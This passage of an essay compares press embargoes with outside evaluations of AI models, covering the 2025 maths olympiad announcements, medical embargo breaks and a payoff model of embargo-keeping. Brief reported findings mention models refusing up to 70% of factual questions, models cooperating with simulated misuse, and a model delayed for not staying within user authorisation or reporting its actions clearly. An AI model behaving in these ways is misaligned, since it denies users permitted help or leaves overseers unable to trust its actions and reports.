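The *Journal of the American Medical Association* ignored that limit when it blacklisted Pat Anstett over independent reporting in 2002. Oransky recalls the case in *Embargo Watch* alongside one from 2021, when the American Medical Association, the journal's publisher, released a report on its efforts to fight racism a day early because a news outlet had declined a request to honour the embargo and had already covered the report. Going by the quotation in Oransky's headline, the association accepted that the outlet's refusal "was certainly their right".

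Two cases 19 years apart can't show that attitudes have changed. Oransky mentions Anstett's case in only one sentence, so it is weak evidence for any general claim about journals.

The nearest equivalent in AI to independent reporting is testing a model only after its release, as METR did for its three reports on Chinese models. A reviewer who does only this has no early access to lose, but developers could retaliate in other ways. A developer could close a critic's account if the model is available only through its own service, but it can't take back a model that the critic has downloaded. An organisation that also does early testing has more to lose, because a harsh report on today's model might lead the developer to deny it access to the next one, just as Anstett's story led to a loss of access with the journal.

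No developer appears to have punished a reviewer in this way, so half of the prediction remains untested. A researcher could look for a subtler effect by comparing what reviewers with and without early access write about the same model after its release. If those with early access were consistently milder about similar results, that would suggest that fear of losing access affects what reviewers write even when no contract applies. The comparison would have to account for early testers knowing more, since the developer's evidence might give them good reasons to be milder.

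The other half of the prediction fits well, and it may matter more in AI than in science news. Usually only the journal and the authors have a copy of a finding, but AI developers often work on similar problems with similar methods. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in internet cryptography that each company's researchers had found separately. If only one company had asked its reviewers to keep quiet, their promise would not have bound the other company.

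## What happened when rival AI developers were asked to hold back results?

In July 2025 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, asked AI companies to wait before announcing their models' results on that year's problems. OpenAI published its result on the day of the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind did so two days later. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, waited until the date the organisers had chosen. All three had a result to announce at the same time, so the episode is close to a natural experiment on whether rival developers will hold back good news.

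The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, and 67 of the 630 contestants reached that score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35, from the same five problems. Because neither had a better score to announce, announcing first mattered more.

### A date that nobody signed

Holding back results had been easier in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard. Oliver Nash, who worked on that entry, recalled in *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), a thread on a mathematicians' forum, that the team promised to share nothing until the competition finished. Google apparently had no close rival that year, so it lost little by waiting.

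By 2025 people expected several companies to do well. On June 28 Joseph Myers, one of the coordinators who mark the contestants' work, posted in another thread, Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025). He warned that AI teams in a hurry might announce results while many of the people who could comment were busy at the olympiad or travelling home. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard worried that companies with poor results would not announce them at all.

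According to Myers, the coordinators' general view was that companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony, to keep attention on the students. But he published this only after OpenAI's announcement, and there is no public evidence that anyone had told OpenAI beforehand.

The olympiad's board made a more specific request to the companies cooperating with it. Harmonic wrote on X that the board had asked it and the other participating companies to hold their results until July 28, nine days after the ceremony. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct, said the companies had agreed to this date at meetings with IMO representatives on July 16. The agreement seems to have been oral, since *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that no formal agreements or regulations governed AI participation.

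Google DeepMind and Harmonic were part of this arrangement, but OpenAI was not. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who explained that the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to discuss a version of the contest in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language option.

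### Nine days in July

On Saturday, July 19, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced on X that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard. Three former olympiad medallists had graded the model's proofs for OpenAI, which also posted the proofs online. In *IMO 2025* (2025), a volunteer who helped to set and grade the problems complains that the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals.

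At the dinner after the ceremony, the same volunteer writes, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. *A brief perspective*, written by a coordinator, also describes company representatives doing this, presumably so that they could publish quickly, and explains why a verdict obtained this way means little. Coordinators normally use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders, and discuss scripts with one another to keep the marks consistent. Defenders of embargoes say that a race to publish leads to careless checking, which nearly happened in this case.

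While Google waited, OpenAI got the headlines, and a rumour spread that Google's public relations department was delaying the company's result. Willison repeated the rumour, then corrected it. A company that keeps an embargo can look slow unless it explains its silence, as Harmonic did by announcing when it would release its results.

Google DeepMind announced its results on Monday, July 21. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the company said it had waited, out of respect for the students, for the IMO to certify them. Harmonic kept to the July 28 date, although two much larger companies had already announced the same achievement.

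Members of the forum where Myers had posted also held a small embargo. In Asher's *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (2025), Justin Asher and Jason Rute proposed that members stop discussing OpenAI's model until the other companies had reported. Twelve minutes after a member mentioned Google's announcement, another asked whether it was safe to declare the embargo over. Asher still wanted to hold off on technical discussion because Harmonic and others had not reported, but by then people were speculating about Google's methods.

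### Who had promised what?

In the Ars Technica article *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, Edwards (2025) wrote that OpenAI had announced its result despite an embargo request to AI companies. Brown disputed this. An early post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, passed on a friend's more serious claim that OpenAI had not even waited for the ceremony.

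| Question | Account critical of the company | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone asked OpenAI to wait a week? | Edwards: the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until July 28 | Brown: a board member asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and nobody asked for longer |
| Did OpenAI wait until the ceremony ended? | *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*: it announced before the ceremony | Brown: it announced at about 6 p.m. local time, after the ceremony |
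| Did Google break its promise? | Ars Technica: OpenAI's announcement prompted Google to bring its own forward from the agreed date | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive: the company now had permission to share its results |

Both accounts of the request to OpenAI could be true. The board set July 28 for companies cooperating with it, while Brown says OpenAI spoke to a single board member, who may have passed on only the minimum. Neither side has published the exchange. OpenAI could probably have learned about the later date by asking, but failing to ask would not amount to breaking a promise.

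The evidence favours OpenAI on whether it waited until after the ceremony. *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer who was there and had no wish to defend the company, puts the announcement after the students received their medals. Myers complained that OpenAI had announced before the closing *party*, which took place after the ceremony, and someone may have confused the two events.

Google's case is harder to judge. El País reported in March 2026 that, according to one grader, Google saw each hour of delay as an embarrassment. That fits the Ars Technica report, but it doesn't contradict Hassabis, because Google may have been impatient and still asked for and received the board's consent to announce early. Google DeepMind (2025) included a statement from Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirming the score of 35 and praising the solutions. Dolinar could have written it for publication on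 July 28, but he would have had good reason to object if Google had used it a week early without permission, and there is no sign that he did. So Google probably kept its word, in the narrow sense that it had permission to announce when it did.

The public record doesn't show whether the board lifted the embargo for everyone, as journals usually do after someone breaks one, or only for Google. If it was lifted for everyone, Harmonic chose to wait anyway. If only for Google, the company that followed the original request most strictly was treated worst.

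### What did OpenAI lose?

The organisers do not appear to have imposed any penalty. When the Australian newsletter The Sizzle asked the host organisation, the Australian Maths Trust, about the controversy, the trust pointed to a statement in which Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, such as how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped. Dolinar almost certainly wrote the statement before OpenAI's announcement, because it mentions an update due "later this morning" and OpenAI announced in the evening. The statement was a caution about every company's results, although The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025) treats it as a rebuke of OpenAI.

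The organisers had little they could withhold from the companies. Anyone can test a model on the problems once the exam is over, and OpenAI already had its own model and graders. In a news embargo, the source controls the information and gives it to reporters early, but here each company had its own results and the olympiad was asking it to delay publishing them.

IMO coordinators marked the cooperating companies' work but not OpenAI's. Hassabis said Google's was the first AI system to receive an official gold-level grading. Outside marking had some value, since Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods had not been disclosed before the contest. But *IMO 2025*, written by a volunteer, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is not the full marking process.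 OpenAI also made certification less valuable by posting its proofs, which mathematicians could check for themselves. Readers can't check a safety evaluation of an unreleased model in the same way.

OpenAI lost some goodwill. Myers reported that the olympiad's jury and coordinators generally found announcements so close to the event "rude and inappropriate", and said that the IMO's secretary general was happy for him to pass this on. Buzzard called OpenAI's haste distasteful. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* later complained more broadly about companies that seek publicity "on market timelines" before mathematicians have evaluated their results. Such disapproval probably matters less to a company whose customers and investors mostly aren't mathematicians than colleagues' disapproval matters to a reporter, though it could matter when the company wants to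 hire mathematicians.

### How much can one olympiad prove?

The olympiad shows that a host can't count on holding a capable outsider to its release date, and that one outsider's announcement can be enough to end an insider's wait. It is much weaker evidence of how often developers break promises, because OpenAI had not accepted the later date and Google probably had permission to change it. The nearest parallel in journalism is the Mars water story of 2000.

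The companies also chose whether to cooperate, so this was not a controlled comparison. Harmonic may have waited because it takes promises more seriously than Google does, or because it had less to gain by hurrying. OpenAI had already taken the first headlines, and Harmonic's work in Lean was different enough to make news of its own. One company of each kind is too few to show which explanation is right.

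All three companies also had good news to report. A developer with an unfavourable safety evaluation would normally want a longer delay, and the reviewer would be the one tempted to publish early. The olympiad is therefore a reasonable guide to capability results that a developer wants to publicise, but a poor guide to findings it would rather hide.

### The informatics olympiad writes some rules

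A few days later, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, faced the same problem in Sucre, Bolivia. According to the minutes of its governing committee (IOI, 2025), one AI company was competing on site and two were taking part remotely. The president told the committee that the companies had signed no agreements and that only the on-site company had a protocol. One member, Benjamin Burton, described the backlash at the mathematical olympiad as a cautionary tale and hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines".

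The committee then considered a set of draft terms, and nobody objected:

- No company could publish until August 9 at 7:30 p.m. Bolivian time, a week after the start of the closing ceremony. The time was the same for all.
- The IOI had to approve each announcement, but should not withhold approval unreasonably.
- Companies should not mention one another in their published results.
- Remote entrants had to state that nobody had supervised them for human help.

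These terms fix several weaknesses in the mathematical olympiad's request. They set a single time for everyone and give a reason for the delay, which was partly to let the two sides agree on wording. Like OpenAI's contracts with outside reviewers, they combine an embargo with a right of approval, but here a developer needed the host's approval, and the host could not unreasonably withhold it.

OpenAI, which had entered the remote contest, announced a gold-level score on August 11, two days after the embargo ended. Less than a month earlier, it had published within hours of a closing ceremony. The change is consistent with the idea that a developer is more likely to wait when it has joined an event and knows that its rivals must wait too, though OpenAI may just have needed the extra time in August.

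The minutes don't mention a penalty for publishing early. Enforcing one might have been awkward because the AI companies were paying the IOI what its treasurer called substantial amounts, whereas a journal doesn't depend on payments from the reporters it might ban.

Delegates supported a future AI contest by 32 votes to 1 in a straw poll, with a strong push to hold it only on site. The committee that prepares the problems also advised this after the event, to rule out uncontrolled human help and leaked tasks. A host that supervises the test can offer a verified result, which gives a developer a reason to accept its rules. The newer International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has gone further by issuing written rules for AI entrants ahead of its 2026 contest (IOAI, 2026). These rules cover entry, ranking and the publication of results.

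### Shanghai, 2026

The next mathematical olympiad ended in Shanghai on July 20, 2026. Two days later, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) had scored 42 out of 42. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system the same day. The two companies were the first AI developers to publish results from the contest, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP story.

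AI entries look more tightly organised than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and they had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the tests prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

Both companies nevertheless announced their results well within the week that coordinators had wanted them to wait in 2025. No public rule on the timing of announcements seems to have applied, so it would be unfair to call this an embargo break. The IMO (2026) notice about the closing ceremony congratulated the students and didn't mention AI. Any request for a delay had no visible effect, and if the organisers made none, they may have decided it was no longer worth asking.

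In 2025, the gold-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems came from experimental models, so the companies controlled when the news came out. In 2026, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had given that year's problems to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and that all four had scored a perfect 42. An investor with access to the right models could now get such results himself, and an agreement among developers would not have stopped him from posting them.

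### When two rivals published together

Developers can sometimes coordinate. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety and alignment tests on the other's models. They relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings on August 27.

Some findings were awkward for both companies. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its o3 and o4-mini models answered more often but made more errors. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Claude models with simulated attempts at misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as or better than Claude models in much of the testing.

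Waiting was easier than it had been at the olympiad. Only two companies were involved, and both had agreed to take part. Each also held findings about the other, so if one had published early to embarrass its rival, the rival could have done the same that day. The olympiad's organisers had no comparable way to respond to OpenAI. The companies also had no medal to announce, and because they used different tests and didn't try to produce an exact ranking, publishing early would have brought little more than a day of attention.

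The models were also already on sale, so neither company had to trust the other with its next model, and a leak could not spoil a launch or reveal to a competitor what was coming. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, between the testing and the publication, but the exercise did not include it.

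## Why does the threat of exclusion weigh less on a developer than on a journalist?

When *Nature* drops a reporter from its press list, the reporter loses early copies that only *Nature* can supply. If an outside reviewer refuses to work with a developer, the developer still has its model and its own test results and can publish both immediately. It loses only the ability to say that this reviewer has checked them.

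An outside reviewer's endorsement has some value to a developer. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it mentioned that outside groups had evaluated the model. But a developer can often get an endorsement from another reviewer, and it can sell a model without one.

### A company that kept its data

Medical companies are more like AI developers than newspapers are, because a company that sponsors a trial of its own device usually has the results whether or not anyone invites it to present them. In March 2013 the American College of Cardiology was due to open its annual meeting in San Francisco with PREVAIL, a trial of Boston Scientific's Watchman, a device that closes off a small pouch in the heart where clots can form. The trial compared the Watchman with the blood thinner warfarin in 407 patients with an irregular heartbeat.

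Boston Scientific emailed the key results to investors at 6:30 a.m. Eastern time on the day of the talk, Ko (2013) reports in *ACC 2013*. The college cancelled the talk about an hour before it was due to start, according to Cardiovascular Business' *ACC*.

Boston Scientific (2013) said it had broken the embargo inadvertently. Its press release supports this, because it says the lead investigator presented the data "today", which suggests it was written to go out after the talk.

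The college cancelled the talk, but it could not withhold the results, which it had already sent to journalists under embargo. The slides reached the media, and the news site TCTMD had the preliminary analysis online the same day. Boston Scientific could also still present at other societies' meetings. It later presented four-year results from an older Watchman trial at one of them, and its shares rose 10.9% to their highest price in a year, according to MassDevice. The older trial's results were much better than PREVAIL's, so the share price doesn't measure how much the cancelled talk hurt the company.

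The penalty also fell on David Holmes of the Mayo Clinic, who was to give the talk but hadn't sent the email. He was extremely disappointed but accepted that the college was justified, according to NEJM's *Following an Embargo Break PREVAIL Trial Won’t be Presented at ACC* (2013).

The email also gave investors the company's interpretation of a complicated result first. PREVAIL had met two of its three main goals, but two of the three depended on comparisons at 18 months, which only 88 of the 407 patients had reached. The company claimed "positive clinical outcomes" in the headline of its press release, while several experts told NEJM's blogger that it was hard to conclude anything yet. A developer with a mixed safety evaluation could likewise gain by publishing its own account before the reviewer's.

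### An early reader who disliked the result

Reporters usually break embargoes to be first with the news, whereas a developer that sees a reviewer's critical report in advance is tempted to attack it before anyone else can read it.

The cardiologist Martin Leon was in a similar position in 2007. He was a well-known supporter of stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, and had reviewed the manuscript of the COURAGE trial for NEJM. The trial found that intensive drug treatment worked as well as stents for many patients with stable heart disease. On March 25, two days before the results were due, Leon told a symposium that the trial "was rigged to fail, and it did". Boston Scientific, a stent maker, had sponsored the symposium, according to KevinMD (2007).

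The *Wall Street Journal*'s health blog reported the remark, and the journal and the college lifted their embargoes a day early. KevinMD's *COURAGE trial* (2007) recounts that Leon denied violating "the spirit or the substance" of the embargo and said an overenthusiastic reporter had taken opinions for facts. William Boden, the trial's lead author, thought the leaks were part of a "premeditated campaign" to discredit the findings. KevinMD's *COURAGE embargo* (2007) cites a MedPage Today investigation that found a pattern of hints about the results, mixed with criticism of the trial's design. Whatever Leon intended, the public heard the result along with a hostile verdict on it before anyone could read the paper.

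NEJM banned Leon for five years from reviewing studies and from writing editorials or review articles, The Scientist reported. The college barred Leon from its 2008 meeting "as a presenter, reviewer, or panelist", according to Patient Care Online. These bans were long by the standards of the press, but Leon lost honours and influence and could still do research. By 2019 Leon was a lead investigator on a heart-valve trial that NEJM was publishing.

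NEJM could do without Leon because it had plenty of other reviewers. An outside reviewer has far fewer developers to work with. If it stopped working with one, the public would also lose the reviewer's assessment of that company's next model, which would defeat the purpose of having a reviewer.

A developer has good reason to doubt that a reviewer would carry out a threat to exclude it. The developer's own threat to exclude the reviewer is more believable, because it can choose another reviewer for its next model. In a news embargo, the journal restrains reporters by controlling their access, but in AI the developer usually controls access, even though it is often the party whose conduct needs restraining.

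### When rivals decide at the same time

The earlier condition for keeping an embargo looked at one journalist's choice and ignored what competitors might do. Developers with similar results to announce may have to decide at the same time, without knowing each other's plans. Let g again be the gain from being first, and let L be the loss from being beaten. Before any punishment, a developer's payoffs are:

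| | Rival waits | Rival moves early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | 0 | −L |
| Developer moves early | g | 0 |

If both move early, neither gets a lead, so the payoff is 0. Moving early therefore improves the developer's position by g if the rival waits and by L if the rival doesn't. Let r now stand for the chance that the rival moves early, q for the chance that the host catches and excludes the developer, and V for the value of staying in the arrangement. Moving early pays if

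(1 − r)g + rL > qV

Suppose that g = 5 and L = 15, so being beaten hurts three times as much as being first helps. Suppose also that exclusion is certain and permanent, that access is worth 1 per round, and that each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Then V = 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Moving early pays if 5 + 10r > 9, so waiting is stable only while r is below 0.4.

These invented numbers show how the fear that an embargo will be broken can lead developers to break it. If each developer thinks the other has a 30% chance of publishing early, publishing early is worth 8, less than the 9 it would lose by being excluded, so both wait. If a rumour raises that chance to 50%, publishing early is worth 10, so both do it. Neither gets a lead, and the host excludes both, leaving each 9 worse off than if both had waited.

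In this example, a developer that trusts its rival to wait prefers to wait too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Commentators often compare developers' choices about restraint to that dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The comparison fits this example if the chance of punishment falls to one half, because qV is then 4.5, less than the 5 that a developer gains by beating a rival who waits. Two companies that would keep an embargo under a strict host could therefore both break it under a lenient one.

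A host may also hesitate to punish when everyone has broken the embargo, since excluding them all would leave it with nobody. If developers expect the host to exclude only a lone offender, the expected loss from moving early falls to 9(1 − r), and waiting is stable only while r is below about 0.21.

The same condition applies to journalists, who also compete with one another. But they lose less when a rival publishes first, because the source usually lifts the embargo for everyone.

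**Few rounds.** A science reporter can expect new papers every week, while a developer's major releases are usually months apart. The longer the gap, the more can happen before the next round: the company may fall behind, or the arrangement may collapse. That lowers the discount factor. Small changes make a large difference when everything else in the example stays the same:

| Discount factor per round | Value of staying in (V) | What the developer should do |
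|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | Move early, whatever the rival does |
| 0.9 | 9 | Wait if r is below 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 19 | Wait, whatever the rival does |

Releases have become more frequent, which should make the threat of exclusion weigh more. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* points out that Claude Opus 4.6 came only two months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). But if a company believes that one release could decide who leads the market, g and L for that release may be larger than the value of all later rounds combined.

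A host can't exclude a developer that never joined. At the 2025 mathematical olympiad, a company outside the arrangement published first. Even if every member is trustworthy, r can't fall below the chance that an outsider does this. The risk also grows with the number of rivals. If five rivals each have an independent 10% chance of moving early, the chance that at least one does is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), which is just high enough to make waiting a mistake in the original example.

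Developers make the same argument about much larger acts of restraint. Anthropic has argued that a pause in development by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In February 2026 it also gave up a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI when rivals had nearly caught up, Dawn reports. Apparently the company was unwilling to wait alone and risk being beaten. A developer gives up far less by announcing a test result a week late than by pausing development, so an embargo should be easier to keep, but the same companies will be watching each other.

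Rivals could lower r by telling one another that they intend to wait, but they may need legal advice first. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. An agreement about when to announce results is narrower but still between competitors.

### Same-day launches in 2026

On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The launches came minutes apart, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). OODA Loop's trade brief *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* states that OpenAI timed its announcement to coincide with Anthropic's, but gives no evidence of intent. It also places the launches on a Wednesday, although February 5 was a Thursday.

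The two companies did the same at least twice more that year. Nolan reports that on September 22 they released cheaper models within hours of each other, days after both had called for slower development at the frontier. *一个抢入口一个拼低价，两大模型厂商同日上新* (吕, 2026) reports another shared launch date, October 7. Some of this could be chance. If each company made 12 announcements a year on random working days, they would share a date about 0.6 times a year (12 × 12 ÷ 250), and more often if both preferred the middle of the week. Three shared dates, one with launches minutes apart, look more like the companies were watching each other, but they don't prove it.

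These launches are evidence of how quickly a developer can respond to a rival, though no embargo is known to have covered them. A company with a finished model and a launch ready can respond almost immediately, which makes being beaten less damaging. In the example, if a fast response cuts L from 15 to 8, moving early is worth at most 8, and waiting is the better choice even if the rival is certain to break the embargo.

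Being first by an hour may not be worth much either. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) describes comparing the two models by using both for several days and barely looking at their evaluation scores. The differences turned out to be small. If customers choose models this way, g is lower than developers may think, though a developer still acts on what it believes a lead is worth.

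However, when a company brings a launch forward to respond to a rival, outside reviewers may lose testing time that they can't make up. Both February launches left questions open. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence of that capability but couldn't rule it out. Neither gap shows that rivalry cut the testing short. But if a reviewer's testing window ends at launch, a rival's decisions can shorten it, even if the reviewer has no dealings with that rival.

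### What else a developer could lose

Exclusion is only part of the cost of a broken promise. Developers also need customers, regulators, employees and future reviewers to trust them. Let B be the expected damage to that trust, so that moving early pays only if

(1 − r)g + rL > qV + B

In the original example, where a developer loses 15 if it is beaten, a B of 6 raises the right-hand side to 15. The developer then has nothing to gain by moving early, even if it is certain that its rival will. The risk to its reputation could therefore deter the developer when the threat of exclusion can't, if enough people notice the break and care about it.

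OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that trust can outweigh a launch date. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but put it on hold just before its developer conference on September 29. According to *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them clearly what it had done. Some investment bank analysts thought the delay was also good business, because an accident could bring claims from customers, penalties from regulators and a lasting loss of trust.

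OpenAI's own tests prompted the delay, not a promise to a reviewer. The delay also hurt OpenAI less than it might seem, because the company offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which performs almost as well as Astra in coding and computer use, at a fifth of the price. Still, a developer that gives up a flagship launch to avoid losing customers' trust might also wait a week for a reviewer's report, if customers cared about it.

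It is uncertain how much customers would care about a broken embargo. Nolan describes businesses that are watching their AI budgets closely and two developers in a price war. A customer comparing prices may never hear that one of the developers published an evaluation three days early. Unlike a data leak, which harms customers directly, a broken embargo mainly harms the reviewer.

Regulators have power over a company that no embargo host has. The US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the Watchman device in 2010, and Boston Scientific planned to submit the PREVAIL data in support of a new application. The company could do without one conference talk, but it needed the agency's approval to sell the device in the United States. Frontier developers have less to fear from US regulators at present, but governments are deciding how far to rely on voluntary arrangements, and a company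 that breaks one gives them a reason to legislate instead.

Employees may be a stronger restraint. Senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a joint statement in 2026 on the pressure on every company not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Employees with these views might object if their company broke a safety commitment for a headline, and rival companies would gladly hire them. However, they work for companies that keep launching on the same day as each other, so their disapproval hasn't stopped the race.

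If a developer breaks an agreement, the reviewer can tell readers, which harms the reviewer less than walking away. It can also ask for stricter terms next time and warn other reviewers to do the same. But a developer's reputation suffers only if outsiders can tell that it broke its word, which is often disputed. Boston Scientific said that its email was a mistake, Leon denied breaking the embargo, and OpenAI said that nobody had asked it to wait longer than it did at the olympiad. Customers and regulators can't easily judge such a defence when the terms of the agreement are confidential, as they are in OpenAI's contracts with its reviewers.

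## Can early information be exploited without publishing it?

Silent use means profiting from early information without publishing it. A doctor who reads embargoed trial results can sell shares in the drug's maker the same afternoon, and an AI developer that hears about a rival's test scores can bring its own launch forward. Neither publishes anything, so nobody can point to a broken embargo.

The threat of losing early access doesn't work well against people who use the information without publishing it. Unlike an early news story, a share sale or a new launch date doesn't reveal what the seller or developer had read, and there is usually an innocent explanation. A doctor who sold shares may have needed the money, and a developer that changed its launch date may have finished its model early.

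In the earlier model, q was the chance that the source catches and punishes someone. If someone uses the information without publishing it, the source has to notice that something happened and then trace it to a person. Suppose it notices one case in five, traces one in ten of those, and always punishes the culprit. Then q is only 0.02 (0.2 × 0.1). A permanent ban, which took 99 weeks of access away from the journalist in the earlier example, would deter only people who stand to gain less than about two weeks of access is worth.

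### The oncology abstracts

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) used to send members a book of study abstracts about a month before its large annual cancer conference so that they could decide which sessions to attend. Some members worked as market analysts, and others were willing to share what they read. According to The Cancer Letter's *ASCO Ends Early Distribution Of Abstracts* (2003), analysts' reports circulated on Wall Street before the meeting, sometimes with the full text of abstracts. Share prices swung so visibly in those weeks that one analyst called the swings the "ASCO Effect".

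In 2001 Adam Feuerstein, a reporter for the financial news service TheStreet.com, wrote about abstracts that had appeared in these analysts' reports. ASCO refused him press credentials for that year's meeting. Whoever had given the abstracts to the analysts was much harder to identify than Feuerstein, who had published a story.

The next year ASCO printed a confidentiality notice inside the cover of the book, forbidding members and registrants to release the contents early, but the leaks continued. Investors traded heavily in Genentech, ImClone Systems and two other companies before the 2002 meeting, partly because a flaw in ASCO's website had briefly exposed some abstracts.

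In January 2003 ASCO announced that nobody would get the book of abstracts until the first day of the meeting. Its chief executive, Charles Balch, said the board's only choices were to release the abstracts to everyone or to no one before the meeting. ASCO also began lifting the press embargo at the start of each session instead of the end, because even a lag of a few minutes gave some traders an advantage.

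By 2007, however, members were getting the book early again, about two weeks before the meeting, with explicit instructions not to trade on it. The society sent it to 24,000 physicians that May. Patient Care's *ASCO Abstract Book May Covertly Reach Wall Street Insiders*, summarising the *Wall Street Journal*'s findings, reports that within days ImClone's shares had fallen by more than 9% and Regeneron's by almost 15%, while Onyx's had risen by almost 10%.

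These price moves are weak evidence by themselves, since some drug shares rise or fall sharply in most weeks and the newspaper picked examples that had moved sharply. The investors' statements are stronger evidence. Many told the newspaper they had obtained the abstracts, and some said they had traded on them. They argued that the embargo didn't bind them because they had received the abstracts from third parties.

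ASCO replied that anyone who breached its policy was breaking securities rules and risked prosecution. It also said that holding the book back would inconvenience its members, and that it served them, "not Wall Street". But Moon (2007), in *Giving doctors insiders view*, pointed out that a threat of prosecution is hard to carry out against 24,000 suspects. Jay Markowitz, an analyst at the investment firm T. Rowe Price, said in *Mass of cancer research put online* (Babin, 2008) that it was very difficult to control so many people with "just a piece of paper".

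In 2008 the society stopped giving members the abstracts before the public. It posted them online for everyone at 9 p.m. Eastern time on May 15, about two weeks before the meeting. OncLive's *ASCO Policy Change Creates Massive Avalanche of Pre-Meeting Data* (2008) describes the release of nearly 5,000 studies at once. Doctors could still plan their schedules, but members no longer had early information to sell or give away.

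Kevin Schulman, a professor at Duke University, objected to the change, saying that abstracts contain only partial results and that investors would speculate on them. He wanted the society to release the studies only to people at the event. His objection has some merit, but before the change, the few investors who could see the abstracts were already trading on the same partial results.

ASCO has kept the public release for most studies. For the 2024 meeting, regular abstracts came out at 5 p.m. on May 23, but "late-breaking" abstracts stayed under embargo until the morning of their presentation (ASCO, *2024 AM Embargo Policy Chart*, 2024).

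OncLive also notes that before 2008 even casual observers could tell which companies had good or bad results coming by watching their share prices. Trading on unpublished results can therefore reveal to the public whether they are good or bad, but by then the people who knew first have already made their money.

### How much of this was insider trading?

The 2008 change let researchers test the suspicion that doctors were trading on the abstracts. *Do Physicians/Researchers Trade Stock Based on Privileged Information?* (2012) compares trading around the conference before the change, when only members had the abstracts during the two weeks before the meeting, with trading after it, when everyone had them.

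If members or their contacts were trading on the abstracts, prices should have drifted during those two weeks in the earlier years, as the information spread from person to person. After 2008, most of the movement should have come soon after the public release. Comparing the two periods is better than picking out a few shares that moved, because the conference and its purpose stayed the same. But the comparison can't show who traded, because a doctor, a hedge fund that hired the doctor and an investor who copied the fund would all leave the same pattern in prices. The financial crisis also began to disrupt markets at about the time the policy changed, which makes the years before and after harder to compare.

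Evidence on drug trials more generally is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Cancer drug trials and company stock go up (and down)* (2011) describes a study of share prices before companies announced cancer trial results. Companies about to report a failure lost an average of 0.7% of their value. The difference between them and companies with good news was not statistically significant at first, but it was when the researchers averaged prices over the 60 days before the announcement. They named insider trading as one possible explanation. Choosing the window that gives the clearest result can exaggerate a pattern, although there was a reason to look at those 60 days, when speculation was likely to be most intense.

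*Stock Market Returns and Clinical Trial Results of Investigational Compounds* examined large drug companies and found no detectable insider trading "at first glance". The two findings may be compatible. One trial can decide the future of a small company with a single drug. A large company has many products, so a leak about any one of them is worth less to a trader and harder to see in the share price.

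Signed contracts don't always stop leaks either. In autumn 2002, analysts telephoned doctors who were testing a lung cancer drug made by Isis Pharmaceuticals. The Seattle Times found that the doctors talked despite their confidentiality contracts, and Isis lost 20% of its value before the bad news became public.

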